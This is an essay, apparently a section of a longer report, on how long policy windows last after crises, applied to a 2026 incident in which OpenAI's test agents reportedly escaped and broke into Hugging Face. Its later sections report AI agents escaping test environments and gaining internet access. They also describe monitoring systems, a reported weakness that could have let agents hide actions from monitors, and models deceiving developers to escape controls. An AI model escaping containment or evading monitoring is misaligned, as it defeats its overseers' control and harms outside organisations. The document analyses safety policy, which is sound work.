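In his 1972 essay *Up and Down with Ecology*, the economist Anthony Downs described how public interest in a problem rises and falls. In his "issue-attention cycle", only specialists worry about the problem for some time. A dramatic event then alarms the public, and people believe the country could solve the problem quickly if it tried. Gradually they learn what a solution would cost and who would have to make sacrifices. Some become discouraged or bored, another issue takes over, and the problem gets only occasional attention for a long time.

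Downs did not say how long each stage lasts, but he thought enthusiasm begins to decline when people understand the cost. An expensive proposal may therefore have less time than a cheap one after the same event.

Gun control is the best-documented American example. In a 2011 Gallup poll, 43 percent of Americans said laws on the sale of firearms should be stricter. That rose to 58 percent in December 2012, days after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut. By the following October it was 49 percent, so more than half of the increase had disappeared in ten months. After the 2018 shooting at a school in Parkland, Florida, support rose from 60 to 67 percent, then fell to 61 percent by October. The rise after Parkland was probably larger than these figures show, because Gallup took the 60 percent reading only days after a mass shooting in Las Vegas.

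Public interest in an issue seems to fade faster than public opinion about it. *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, a textbook chapter from Maricopa Community Colleges, reports that public interest generally falls away within a month of a mass shooting. The chapter takes this figure from another publication and does not explain how it was measured, so it is only a rough guide. The difference between interest and opinion matters to legislators because someone who still supports stricter gun laws may no longer be calling a senator about them.

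Better evidence comes from the Bahamas, where Hurricane Dorian damaged about 9,000 homes in September 2019. Levitt and Olson (2025), in *Public Support for Disaster Risk Reduction*, compared a national survey from 2014 with five more taken in the two years after the storm. Interviewers asked whether building safer homes should take priority over avoiding higher costs. In 2014 about a quarter of people chose safer homes. A month after the storm nearly two-thirds did, and two months after that fewer than half. Support then stayed roughly level, and well above the 2014 figure, until the last survey in the summer of 2021.

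The surveys also asked whether the government should spend more on enforcing building codes, even at the expense of other programmes. Average support fell from 75 to 66 on a 100-point scale between the first and third months, according to Florida International University's project summary, *Public Support for Disaster Risk Reduction Policies in the Bahamas*. It later recovered. Support varied with people's fear of future disasters but not with how badly the storm had affected them. The share of people who thought it very likely that a disaster would kill or seriously injure a family member within 25 years fell from 42 to 29 percent over the two years.

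Unlike most research on the subject, the project began collecting data before anyone knew whether the disaster would change policy, so the researchers did not choose Dorian because of its effect on policy. But the Covid-19 pandemic began about six months after the storm and may have kept people worried about disasters in general. The 2014 survey was also five years old when Dorian struck, and opinion could have shifted before the storm. Levitt and Olson acknowledge both problems.

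The Bahamian government kept acting after the surge in opinion had faded. It created a disaster ministry within weeks of the storm, but Parliament took more than three years, until late 2022, to pass the main law, which added a risk analysis to the building permit process. By then, support had long since fallen from its peak but had not returned to its old level.

Competing news can shorten the period of attention. Thomas Eisensee and David Strömberg, in *News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (2007), examined about 5,000 natural disasters worldwide between 1968 and 2002. The United States was less likely to send relief when a disaster coincided with another newsworthy event, such as the Olympic Games. The Olympics don't affect how much help the victims need, so the most likely explanation is that officials respond to news coverage. An advocate planning for a three-month window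 could lose most of it to an election or a war.

Officials may also be too busy to use the first few weeks of a window. Surminski found that after Hurricane Sandy in 2012, the demands of the emergency limited how far policymakers in New York City could consider longer-term measures. How well a city used the opening depended heavily on its earlier planning and the capacity of its organisations. The useful part of a window may therefore begin some time after the event, when attention is already declining.

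### How long people keep paying

Flood insurance in the United States provides a measure of what people actually pay for, not just what they tell surveys they would accept, because most insured households buy it from a federal programme and have to renew it every year.

The economist Justin Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, used nationwide records of flood insurance and large regional floods to compare the number of policies in flooded communities before and after each flood with the number elsewhere in the same years. Policies per person rose by about 9 percent in the year after a flood, then fell steadily, and the effect had disappeared after roughly nine years. In a town where 10 in every 100 households had insurance, a 9 percent increase would add only about one more.

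A flood does not usually change the long-run risk of flooding much, so the fall in insurance needs another explanation. Gallagher's results best fitted a model in which people learn from recent floods but forget older ones, or never know about them because they moved in later. Insurance purchases also rose, at about a third of the rate, in unflooded communities that shared a television market with a flooded one, so news coverage alone was enough to persuade some people.

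*Policy Tenure Under the U.S. National Flood Insurance Program* (Michel-Kerjan et al., 2012) found that individual households give up sooner. They typically kept new policies bought between 2001 and 2009 for only two to four years.

Insurance loosely resembles a costly alignment technique in that the buyer must repeatedly decide whether to keep paying for protection against something that usually does not happen. But a household's premium is small compared with a developer's computing bill, and a household has no competitors who save money by going without. Both differences suggest that developers would drop an optional safety cost sooner than households drop insurance.

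### Days from event to law

The time between an event and a law is easy to measure, and advocates of preparation often cite the quickest cases. The table also includes slower cases and a bill that was defeated. For bills that became law, the table gives the date the president signed them.

| Event | Decision | Days |
|---|---|---|
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | Bank rescue law, October 3, 2008 | 18 |
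| Chatsworth train collision, September 12, 2008 | Rail safety law, October 16, 2008 | 34 |
| Terrorist attacks, September 11, 2001 | PATRIOT Act, October 26, 2001 | 45 |
| Sandy Hook shooting, December 14, 2012 | Senate rejects wider background checks on gun buyers, April 17, 2013 | 124 |
| Cerritos midair collision, August 31, 1986 | Law requiring collision-avoidance equipment, December 30, 1987 | 486 |
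| *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, March 24, 1989 | Oil Pollution Act, August 18, 1990 | 512 |
| Lehman Brothers bankruptcy, September 15, 2008 | Dodd-Frank Act, July 21, 2010 | 674 |

None of the six laws took between 45 and 486 days to enact, though with so few laws the gap could be chance. The quick ones all had a head start or a deadline. The rail bill was almost finished when the trains collided. About a week after the attacks, the Justice Department sent Congress a draft of the PATRIOT Act that included surveillance powers officials had wanted for years. Markets were collapsing while Congress debated the bank rescue. The slower laws went through the ordinary process of hearings, committee votes and negotiation between the House and Senate.

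The same event can lead to laws at both ends of the table. Lehman's bankruptcy led to an emergency law in under three weeks and to the Dodd-Frank Act, which reorganised American financial regulation, almost two years later. In response to the September 11 attacks, Congress passed the PATRIOT Act, then put airport screening under federal control (69 days after the attacks), created the Department of Homeland Security (440 days) and reorganised the intelligence agencies (1,193 days). Measuring that window only up to the first law would miss more than three years of it.

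A successful bill gives only a lower bound on how long its policy window stayed open. A bill becomes law only if it passes before the window closes, so a law that passed after 34 days shows that the window lasted at least 34 days, but it might have stayed open for another year. Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends, and their statistical methods would work for policy windows too if somebody collected the data.

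Choosing famous cases adds a different bias. Suppose half of all windows last 3 months, half last 24, and every bill takes 12 months to pass. Only the long windows would produce laws, because the short ones would close before a bill could pass. A researcher who measured only the windows that produced laws would conclude that windows last 24 months, although the true average would be 13.5. The table therefore understates how long its own windows lasted and probably overstates how long windows last in general.

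A failed vote is hard to use as evidence of when a window closed. In 2013 a Senate amendment to expand background checks got 54 of the 60 votes it needed, while polls still put public support for universal background checks at around 90 percent. The window may have closed during the four months that senators spent drafting and negotiating, or there may never have been 60 votes. New York had passed a much stricter gun law 32 days after the Sandy Hook shooting, and Connecticut did the same after 111 days, so the shooting opened a window in both states even if it never opened one in the Senate.

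The Dodd-Frank Act provides rare evidence of an upper limit on how long a window stays open. The Democrats, who wrote it, lost their House majority in the November 2010 elections, less than four months after it became law. Such a bill would have had little chance once the new Congress met in January 2011. The window for major financial reform therefore lasted between 22 and 28 months, at least for a law that relied mainly on one party's votes.

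### Whether the law lasts

A window can also close after a law has passed, when the people who pay for a reform try to get rid of it. In *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012), John Coffee, a law professor at Columbia University, argues that the strictness of financial regulation rises after a crisis and falls as the public stops paying attention, a pattern he calls the "regulatory sine curve".

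Coffee's explanation is that some groups organise more easily than others. Millions of investors and taxpayers each benefit a little from strict rules, so few of them will spend time defending those rules. Banks lose a great deal from the same rules and employ people to change them. A crisis temporarily reverses the advantage, because angry voters make politicians willing to offend the industry. Afterwards the industry can try to influence the agencies that write the detailed rules, the agencies' budgets, and later Congresses. Despite its name, the curve has no regular period, so the theory predicts that rules will erode but not when.

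The Dodd-Frank Act has since followed this pattern in part. In December 2014 Congress repealed most of a provision that would have pushed some risky trading out of insured banks. In May 2018, almost eight years after the act became law, Congress raised the size at which a bank automatically faced the strictest supervision from $50 billion of assets to $250 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which had about $209 billion and so fell between the two thresholds, failed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve named weaker supervision as one of the causes in its own review. But most of the act survived, including the consumer protection agency it created, though opponents have repeatedly tried to weaken that agency.

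Roberta Romano, a law professor at Yale, does not regard erosion as a fault. She thinks Congress legislates badly in a financial crisis because it knows too little and reaches for whatever proposals are at hand, so she would have crisis laws expire after a few years unless Congress renewed them. Coffee objects that this would give the industry a scheduled chance to kill the reform when the public was not watching. Under either view, an expensive method that was adopted in haste and turned out not to work would be hard to defend.

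The political scientist Eric Patashnik examined what happens to reforms after enactment in *Reforms at Risk* (2008). His cases are mostly American reforms that served a broad public at the expense of particular groups, and many had nothing to do with a crisis. Congress expanded Medicare to cover catastrophic medical costs in 1988 and repealed almost all of the expansion the next year, after better-off pensioners objected to the extra tax that paid for it. The Tax Reform Act of 1986 removed many exemptions in return for lower rates, but later Congresses restored exemptions and raised rates. Airline deregulation, by contrast, has lasted since 1978.

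Patashnik argues that a reform lasts when it changes the groups that might otherwise reverse it. After deregulation, new airlines entered the market, old ones reorganised their routes, and the agency that had set fares closed. Nobody still had both the desire and the means to restore the old system. The tax reform left the groups that wanted exemptions intact, and they began lobbying again.

Coffee and Patashnik both suggest that a requirement is more likely to last when the affected companies have already made a large, unrecoverable investment. A railroad that has fitted its locomotives for positive train control saves much less by abandoning it than it would have saved by never installing it. A requirement to use a method whose cost recurs with every use is less likely to last, because a company could avoid most of the expense by switching the method off.

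Older research on disasters is more pessimistic. In a 1986 survey of more than 30 years of literature, the sociologist Thomas Drabek suggested that policy changes after a natural disaster are only a short-term response, not a lasting change in priorities (cited in Passerini 2000, *Disasters as Agents of Social Change in Recovery and Reconstruction*). The transport laws in the table are counterexamples to this as a general rule, since airliners still carry the collision-avoidance equipment. But those laws required named companies to install a specific device, whereas much disaster policy consists of plans and budgets that a later government can neglect.

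Some scholars think that another window opens after a law passes, when agencies decide whether and how to carry it out. *Buying Into Buyouts* (Zarb, 2022) argues that when one level of government makes a policy and another carries it out, these "implementation windows" may behave much like ordinary policy windows. A local official who had no part in drafting a national programme would then need a problem, a workable solution and political support of their own before carrying it out. Advocates who got a law passed could therefore still see it fail at this stage, sometimes years later.

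### Windows that reopen or never quite close

The evidence so far mostly concerns sudden events followed by a decline in interest. But some crises last for months or years, and new harm keeps renewing attention. Birkland and three colleagues, in *During Disaster* (2021), argue that the idea of a focusing event fits earthquakes and plane crashes better than pandemics. In a long crisis, people redefine the problem, and governments learn and change their policies before it is over. A single crisis may open several policy windows, each suited to a different proposal.

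Long public attention does not guarantee a law. After the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in April 2010, oil flowed into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days, and the spill took up about a fifth of American news coverage in its first 100 days. The House of Representatives passed a bill on offshore drilling safety that July by 209 to 193, but the Senate never voted on it. The Interior Department tightened its drilling rules under powers it already had, so the window was useful mainly to people with proposals that an agency could adopt alone.

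Zahariadis, in *Agenda-setting and Multiple Streams*, suggests that some windows never close. He distinguishes normal windows, such as the one that Lehman's bankruptcy opened for banking, from windows with a "long shadow", such as American national security since 2001. He hypothesizes that a permanently open window differs from a temporary one more in the range of policies it affects than in the size of each change. The succession of laws after September 11 is consistent with this hypothesis.

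Birkland's earlier research on aviation security shows how proposals can survive from one event to the next. Presidential commissions recommended better screening of passengers and baggage after the bombing of Pan Am flight 103 over Scotland in 1988 and again after TWA flight 800 exploded off New York in 1996. The government adopted some of the recommendations slowly or incompletely. After the 2001 attacks, Congress drew on much the same ideas. The commissions had not foreseen those attacks, but their work was still useful 11 years after the first commission reported and more than four years after the second, because airport screening had changed so little.

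The window for federal gun legislation also reopened. In May 2022 a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas, and 32 days later the most significant federal gun law in almost three decades was in force. It strengthened checks on buyers under 21 but did not extend checks to all private sales. Advocates who missed the opening after Sandy Hook had waited more than nine years for the next one, and the new law was much narrower than what the Senate had rejected in 2013.

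Elections open policy windows on a schedule, and there is some data on how quickly those windows narrow. In *The President's Agenda* (1982), Paul Light traced the domestic proposals that American presidents sent to Congress in their first year. Roughly 70 percent of those sent between January and March eventually became law, compared with about 40 percent of those sent from April to June and 25 percent from July to September. Some of the decline must reflect presidents naturally starting with their most popular and best-prepared ideas. Even so, a proposal that was not ready by inauguration day and had to wait until summer faced much worse odds.

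An American election window often lasts two years at most. Bill Clinton, Barack Obama, Donald Trump in his first term and Joe Biden all took office with majorities in both chambers of Congress, and each lost at least one chamber at the next election. Countries where one party controls the legislature for a full term presumably have longer windows.

### Ranges for each kind of window

These ranges combine the evidence above. They are judgements, and only some of them rest on data that anyone collected systematically.

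| Kind of window | Likely length | Basis | How far to trust it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intense public attention after one event | 1 to 3 months | Polls and surveys after shootings and one hurricane | Moderately, for public opinion |
| Emergency legislation | 2 to 7 weeks to the first law | Three famous American laws | Little; all three are successes |
| Ordinary legislation after an event | 1 to 2 years, occasionally more than 3 | Event-to-law times in the United States and the Bahamas | Little; a lower bound from selected cases |
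| Voluntary spending on protection | Strongest for 1 year, gone in about 9 | Nationwide flood insurance records | Well for households, poorly for companies |
| A new government | Best in the first 3 to 6 months, often over after 2 years | Presidential proposals and American election results | Moderately, for the United States |
| A scheduled decision, such as a budget or expiring law | Weeks to months, with a known date | The legislative calendar | Well |
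| A long-running crisis | As long as the crisis, in several openings | A few cases | Very little |

People often confuse the two rows on legislation and conclude that everything must happen within weeks. A proposal has to be credible within one to three months to benefit from the public's alarm. After that, an established supporter can carry it through a year or two of ordinary procedure, as happened with collision-avoidance equipment and double hulls. $L_c$, the time needed to persuade decision-makers to commit, should therefore be no more than about three months if the method has no supporter in power, but could be perhaps a year if it has one.

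Whether the range is one month or three matters less than when the count begins. Supporters of the slow laws started work within weeks of the accident, and in most cases years before it. A team that began to test a method only after an incident would probably still be arguing about its cost when attention returned to normal. The table includes no cases of a company deciding about its own product. A company can change its practice in days, without a vote, and can reverse the change just as quickly.

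## What AI developers and governments adopted after the 2026 incidents

None of the cases so far involves an AI company deciding about its own product, but one that began in July 2026 does. AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability escaped the test and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on July 21. By November, no incident disclosed by the leading AI companies had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion of damage, according to *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a note by the law firm Baker Botts. The breach counts as a warning shot because it alarmed decision-makers without being a catastrophe.

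### OpenAI's two pauses

OpenAI first stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon restored a more limited way of running code, then decided case by case which remaining work could resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on August 18, announced that the company had also paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold then, while it tested its safeguards on smaller runs. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never before paused any part of its AI development over safety.

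The breach was only one cause of the slowdown. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On August 7 it had announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model that had no part in the breach. Its Preparedness Framework, an internal policy first published in 2023, required it to slow development of such a model until it had the right safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains. Yet in a later account of Astra's development, OpenAI said it paused after the Hugging Face incident to strengthen its training systems. Both accounts could be true, with the policy requiring a slowdown and the breach making it urgent. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI would have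 slowed development for either reason alone.

The framework is the clearest example in this case of something prepared early and used later. Unlike a training method, it also took few resources to maintain, because a rule about pausing can stay in a document for three years without using any computing.

The second pause followed an incident in September, when one of OpenAI's research models used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training of its most capable models. Training resumed on October 1, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Press Trust of India, citing OpenAI's report, dated the incident to September 20, which makes the pause 11 days long. An Associated Press report instead linked the pause to incidents over the summer in which OpenAI's agents probed US government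 websites. OpenAI's report is the better source for the date, though the summer incidents may have affected the decision.

OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and it fixed the flaws they found. One was in Brotli, a widely used tool for compressing data. Brotli's developers had corrected the underlying error in February, but nobody knew then that it was a security problem, so they did not release updated versions until OpenAI disclosed the flaw.

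Outsiders have not fully confirmed that the overhaul worked. On October 22, METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, reported weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since fixed every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood had not checked the fixes.

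### Monitoring and its price

Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring on the work it considered riskiest, mainly the use of frontier models inside the company and the largest reinforcement learning runs. In August it required monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for every model at least as capable as its earlier model Sol. For Astra, it extended the requirement to any use with tools.

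The new system uses small detectors to examine the model's internal activity at every token (a word or word fragment) it produces. Suspicious cases go to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions, any available reasoning, and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, the system pages the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot confirm within another 30 minutes that the alert was false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

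OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the inference computing it covers, meaning the computing a model uses when it runs. The figure varies a good deal between kinds of work. It is the only specific cost that OpenAI gave for its new safeguards, and it allows a rough estimate of the alignment tax. If monitored inference makes up a fraction $f$ of a developer's computing, monitoring raises the total by

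$$0.2f$$

That is 5 percent if $f$ is a quarter and 10 percent if $f$ is a half. OpenAI did not say what $f$ is. The calculation also leaves out staff time and the delays caused by false alarms.

*Reshaping the AI Industry* suggested in 2022 that developers might refuse even a 10 percent increase in training costs. OpenAI has since accepted an overhead of about that size on part of its work, but only after a serious incident. This gives a lower bound on $b$, the multiple of ordinary cost that a developer will accept in a crisis, but not an upper bound, since OpenAI might have paid more for a method it thought worth the money. Still, 1.2 times the ordinary cost on some of its computing is far below the hundredfold increase that training with sparse weights would require.

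OpenAI also announced that it had begun applying what it calls its core alignment techniques to more stages of training for its most capable models. It is improving its reward models, which score a model's behaviour during training, to better detect unsafe actions. It is also training models to be more honest about what they have done and to stop exploiting flaws in how it grades them. It now requires stronger evidence that a model behaves as intended before large training runs go ahead. These measures extend methods OpenAI already used, and it published no estimate of their cost.

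Much of the effort went into security. OpenAI required stronger isolation for any workload that runs model-written code, and more barriers between risky workloads and the internet. It said that meeting the new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In mid-August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still paused because OpenAI had not yet moved them to the more secure environment. It was moving safety and alignment work first.

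### Pledges to pause and pledges to admit evaluators

In February 2026, five months before the breach, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause training if its models became too capable for its safeguards. Semafor reported that month that, under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The promise had been easy to make when the danger seemed distant, but it became harder to keep as competition intensified.

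On August 31, after disclosing that its own models had breached outside organisations during badly configured tests, Anthropic said it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused some higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Anthropic's pledge was looser than OpenAI's, so the fact that it also paused makes it harder to credit OpenAI's framework with OpenAI's pauses. Neither company had to match the other, and each was responding to its own incidents.

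The new commitment from these months was to let independent evaluators work inside AI companies. On September 12, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed this in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, along with coordination within the industry on the speed of progress and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators without waiting for anyone else. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI.

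Embedded evaluators use little computing, so the promise is much cheaper than a pause or a new training method. The drawbacks are lost confidentiality and embarrassment, because outsiders may find problems that the company would have preferred to handle privately, and the METR and Redwood review suggests that they would. If an evaluator finds a gap in a company's monitoring, the company still has to close it, which may cost much more than hosting the evaluator.

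### Audits by accord and by state law

On September 29 President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the agreement as voluntary. Each company is to have controls that watch its models during training and use, a team that checks whether the controls work, an independent external auditor, and a board committee. Trump called the approach "self-policing", according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (Crowell & Moring, 2026). The law firm contrasts the accord with the president's June order, issued before the breach. That order called for a system that was also voluntary but would let the government itself examine frontier models before release.

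The White House then created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to coordinate federal policy. In October it started a 120-day clock and told AI companies to report incidents (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Its report on the risks and opportunities of AI is due in February 2027. On December 3 officials met the companies and set dates for the accord (CNA, 2026, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*). By December 31 each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce how it will monitor whether its models enter systems they shouldn't. By January 31 it is to have minimum internal standards, and it "will aim" to hold the first meeting of its board committee.

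Companies will struggle to hire an auditor by the end of December if there are few to hire. ARI, an AI policy advocacy group, argues that a private market for this kind of assurance does not exist yet and will take time to develop, so the government should do the checking at first. If ARI is right, the accord commits companies to using a service that is not ready. They could meet the deadline by appointing an accounting or consulting firm that has never assessed a frontier model, and the accord would look successful for some time before anyone could judge the audits.

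Illinois enacted mandatory independent audits on July 6, before the attack on Hugging Face began and more than two weeks before OpenAI disclosed its role. Tam's survey of the new rules, *United States*, reports that the audits will be annual and begin in 2028. California's law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents took effect in January 2026, and a similar New York law takes effect in January 2027.

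California's legislature had also been working on outside checks. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, concerned private organisations that would verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, from the same year, concerned registering AI auditors. Both bills predate the breach, though it may have affected their chances of passing.

### How the window in Congress closed and reopened

House members introduced two bills on July 23, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. One, the AI Kill Switch Act from Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and incidents that happen outside structured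 testing. It might therefore not have applied to the Hugging Face breach, which began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released.

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, developed the FRONTIER Act from a draft they had published in June as the Great American AI Act. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes requirements that rise with the size of the developer, including independent audits, incident reporting and assessments of catastrophic risk. *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a comparison with state laws by the think tank FPF, notes that an incident could count as critical under the June draft without causing actual injury or loss. But the draft left out a case that the state laws include, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls or monitoring. The FRONTIER Act's text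 was ready within two days of the disclosure because its sponsors had already spent months on it, but Scott Peters, a Democratic co-sponsor, still said in a statement released by Obernolte's office that "the window to get AI policy right is closing".

By mid-September the policy window seemed to be closing. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their own AI bill, which *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) presented as an unusual moment of cooperation between the parties. But the next day, September 16, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that the chance to act before the November elections was "essentially shut". Senator John Kennedy was trying to pass, without a formal vote, a narrow bill requiring a kill switch that companies would control themselves. He thought anything larger was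 impossible before the elections and probably impossible in the weeks after them. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that eleven AI bills had passed committee over the summer but none had reached the full House.

On September 29, the day of the White House accord, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported that talks between Senators Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar had stalled. Cruz, who chaired the responsible committee, said it could not take up a bill before the election because the parties had not agreed on one. Part of the difficulty was technical. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* had found that states and countries disagreed on key definitions and on which companies to cover, and that such details had often obstructed legislation.

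Intense public attention usually lasts one to three months, and ten weeks had passed since OpenAI's disclosure. If nothing more had happened, this would have been a standard example of a policy window that closed before anyone could use it. Kingdon's first reason that windows close, that decision-makers believe they have dealt with the problem, would also have applied, because the president could point to the accord.

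On November 3 the Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Many voters dislike data centres because of electricity bills and land use, and voters passed more than 40 local measures to restrict them. Because the poll question combined AI with data centres, the 56 percent may include people who have no opinion about alignment.

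In Kingdon's terms, the breach opened a problem window and the election opened a political one. The election date was fixed years earlier, so anyone with a proposal could have planned for it. The proposals that followed were stronger than those from July. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them.

| Bill | Sponsors | Who tests the models | Power over models | Position in early December |
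|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Trahan; Obernolte has not joined the revision | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Revised by Trahan in November |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff, Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Developers need a licence before release | Introduced December 3 |
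| SAFE AI Act | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats; Celeste Maloy, Republican | Government evaluators inside the companies | Models must meet federal standards; government can limit the speed of development | Discussion draft |

All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and leave stronger state laws in place, whereas the original FRONTIER Act would have barred states from adding their own requirements on audits, transparency and incident reporting. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would turn the companies' voluntary promise of embedded evaluators into an obligation, with government staff as the evaluators. It would also let the regulator limit how quickly capabilities grow and require a specified level of human oversight, which could in effect prohibit fully automated AI research.

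A strong bill is much easier to introduce than to pass. Even if every Democrat voted for it, supporters would need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. Trump has resisted anything that might slow the industry. If he vetoed the bill and every member voted, overriding him would take about 31 Republican votes in the House and 11 in the Senate. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear agreement on what a final bill should contain, or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' authority.

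Most provisions of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after enactment, though the Commerce Secretary would gain the power to halt a model in an emergency almost immediately. If the act were signed in March 2027, it would come fully into force in September 2028, more than two years after the breach. That is fast for a safety law, since Congress gave railroads seven years to adopt positive train control, but Hashim considers 18 months very long given the speed of AI development.

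### Whether anyone adopted a costly alignment technique

The table lists the main measures, including some that governments have only proposed and others they adopted before the breach. "Cost" means any figure or description the adopter gave.

| Measure | Did it exist before July 2026? | Adopter | Date | Cost | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses in training | The rule did, in a 2023 policy | OpenAI | Two weeks, announced August 18; 11 days ending October 1 | Delayed research | Both over |
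| Stronger isolation of research systems | In a weaker form | OpenAI | From July | "Great cost", no figure | In place; outsiders had not verified some repairs |
| Monitoring of runs that use tools | Yes, on fewer runs | OpenAI | August | About 20 percent of the inference it covers | Required since August |
| Alignment training at more stages | Yes, at fewer stages | OpenAI | August | No figure | Under way |
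| Embedded outside evaluators | Not as a commitment | Anthropic and OpenAI | September | No figure | Pledged |
| Accord on audits and internal controls | No | White House and six companies | September 29 | No figure | Voluntary; first deadline December 31 |
| Illinois audit law | Yes | Illinois | July 6 | No figure | Audits begin in 2028 |
| FRONTIER Act | Yes, as a June draft | None yet | Introduced July 23 | No figure | Not law |
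| MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | No | None yet | Published by early December | No figure | Not law |

Nearly everything that took effect within three months already existed in some form, which supports premise 4, that decision-makers choose from what already exists. The measures without a direct predecessor were promises and bills, which people can write in a few weeks. Friedman's "ideas lying around" came from industry as well as safety advocates. Anthropic has given members of Congress a draft bill that it would itself be subject to, based on a framework it published in June. According to Baker Botts, the bill would let the government block a model only over a near-term risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion of damage, and only with a federal judge's agreement. It would also override some state laws.

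Whether OpenAI adopted a costly alignment technique depends on how strictly the term is defined. Under a broad definition, monitoring counts because it checks whether a system does what its developers intend. OpenAI did not monitor all runs with tools before July but did so afterwards, at a cost it considered worth reporting. By that definition, the breach led to one example of what advocates of preparation predict. But OpenAI was already monitoring its riskiest work, and it might have extended the system anyway as Astra became more capable. Extending an existing method also takes far less persuasion than adopting a new one.

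The stricter reading requires a method that developers had left unused because it was costly. None of the measures OpenAI announced in August appears to qualify. OpenAI spent its money on monitoring, confining and delaying its models. It did not propose training models with sparse weights, or connecting a sparse model to an ordinary one to expose deception. Nor did it announce that it would accept the monitorability tax, although that required no new engineering.

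The bills also rely on audits, evaluations, incident reports and shutdown powers, which help a government find out about a dangerous model or stop it but don't make the model safer to begin with. The federal standards in the SAFE AI Act could make models safer indirectly. If a regulator demanded evidence about a model's intentions that only an expensive method could provide, developers would have to pay for the method or not release the model. Congress did much the same when it required positive train control without choosing a design. Anyone with a costly technique would therefore benefit from working out now which test the technique lets a model pass.

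### Other causes, and an unfinished case

The breach was one of several alarming events in 2026. Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Washington officials who had dismissed national security concerns about AI began to take them seriously in April, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unprecedented hacking ability. The timing of the president's June order and the June draft of the FRONTIER Act suggests that they followed from this change more than from the breach. In July more than 1,300 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. Whitesides's office describes a bill to monitor self-improving AI as a direct response to that statement. In late autumn a scandal over Nvidia's chip sales to China made members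 of both parties angrier with the industry.

A researcher could separate some of these causes by comparing companies or countries that experienced the breach differently, as the studies of gun laws compared states. That is barely possible here because all the leading American developers heard the same news within days, and the two that acted most visibly were the two whose own models had caused incidents. The dates of what followed the breach are easy to establish, but they do not show what would have happened without it.

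The case provides some evidence about mild warning shots but very little about severe ones. The breach cost far less than the accidents that led to the transport laws, and nobody is known to have died. A crisis that killed people might make companies accept costs that they would not consider in August 2026, or it might lead to a hurried ban that left no room for any alignment method.

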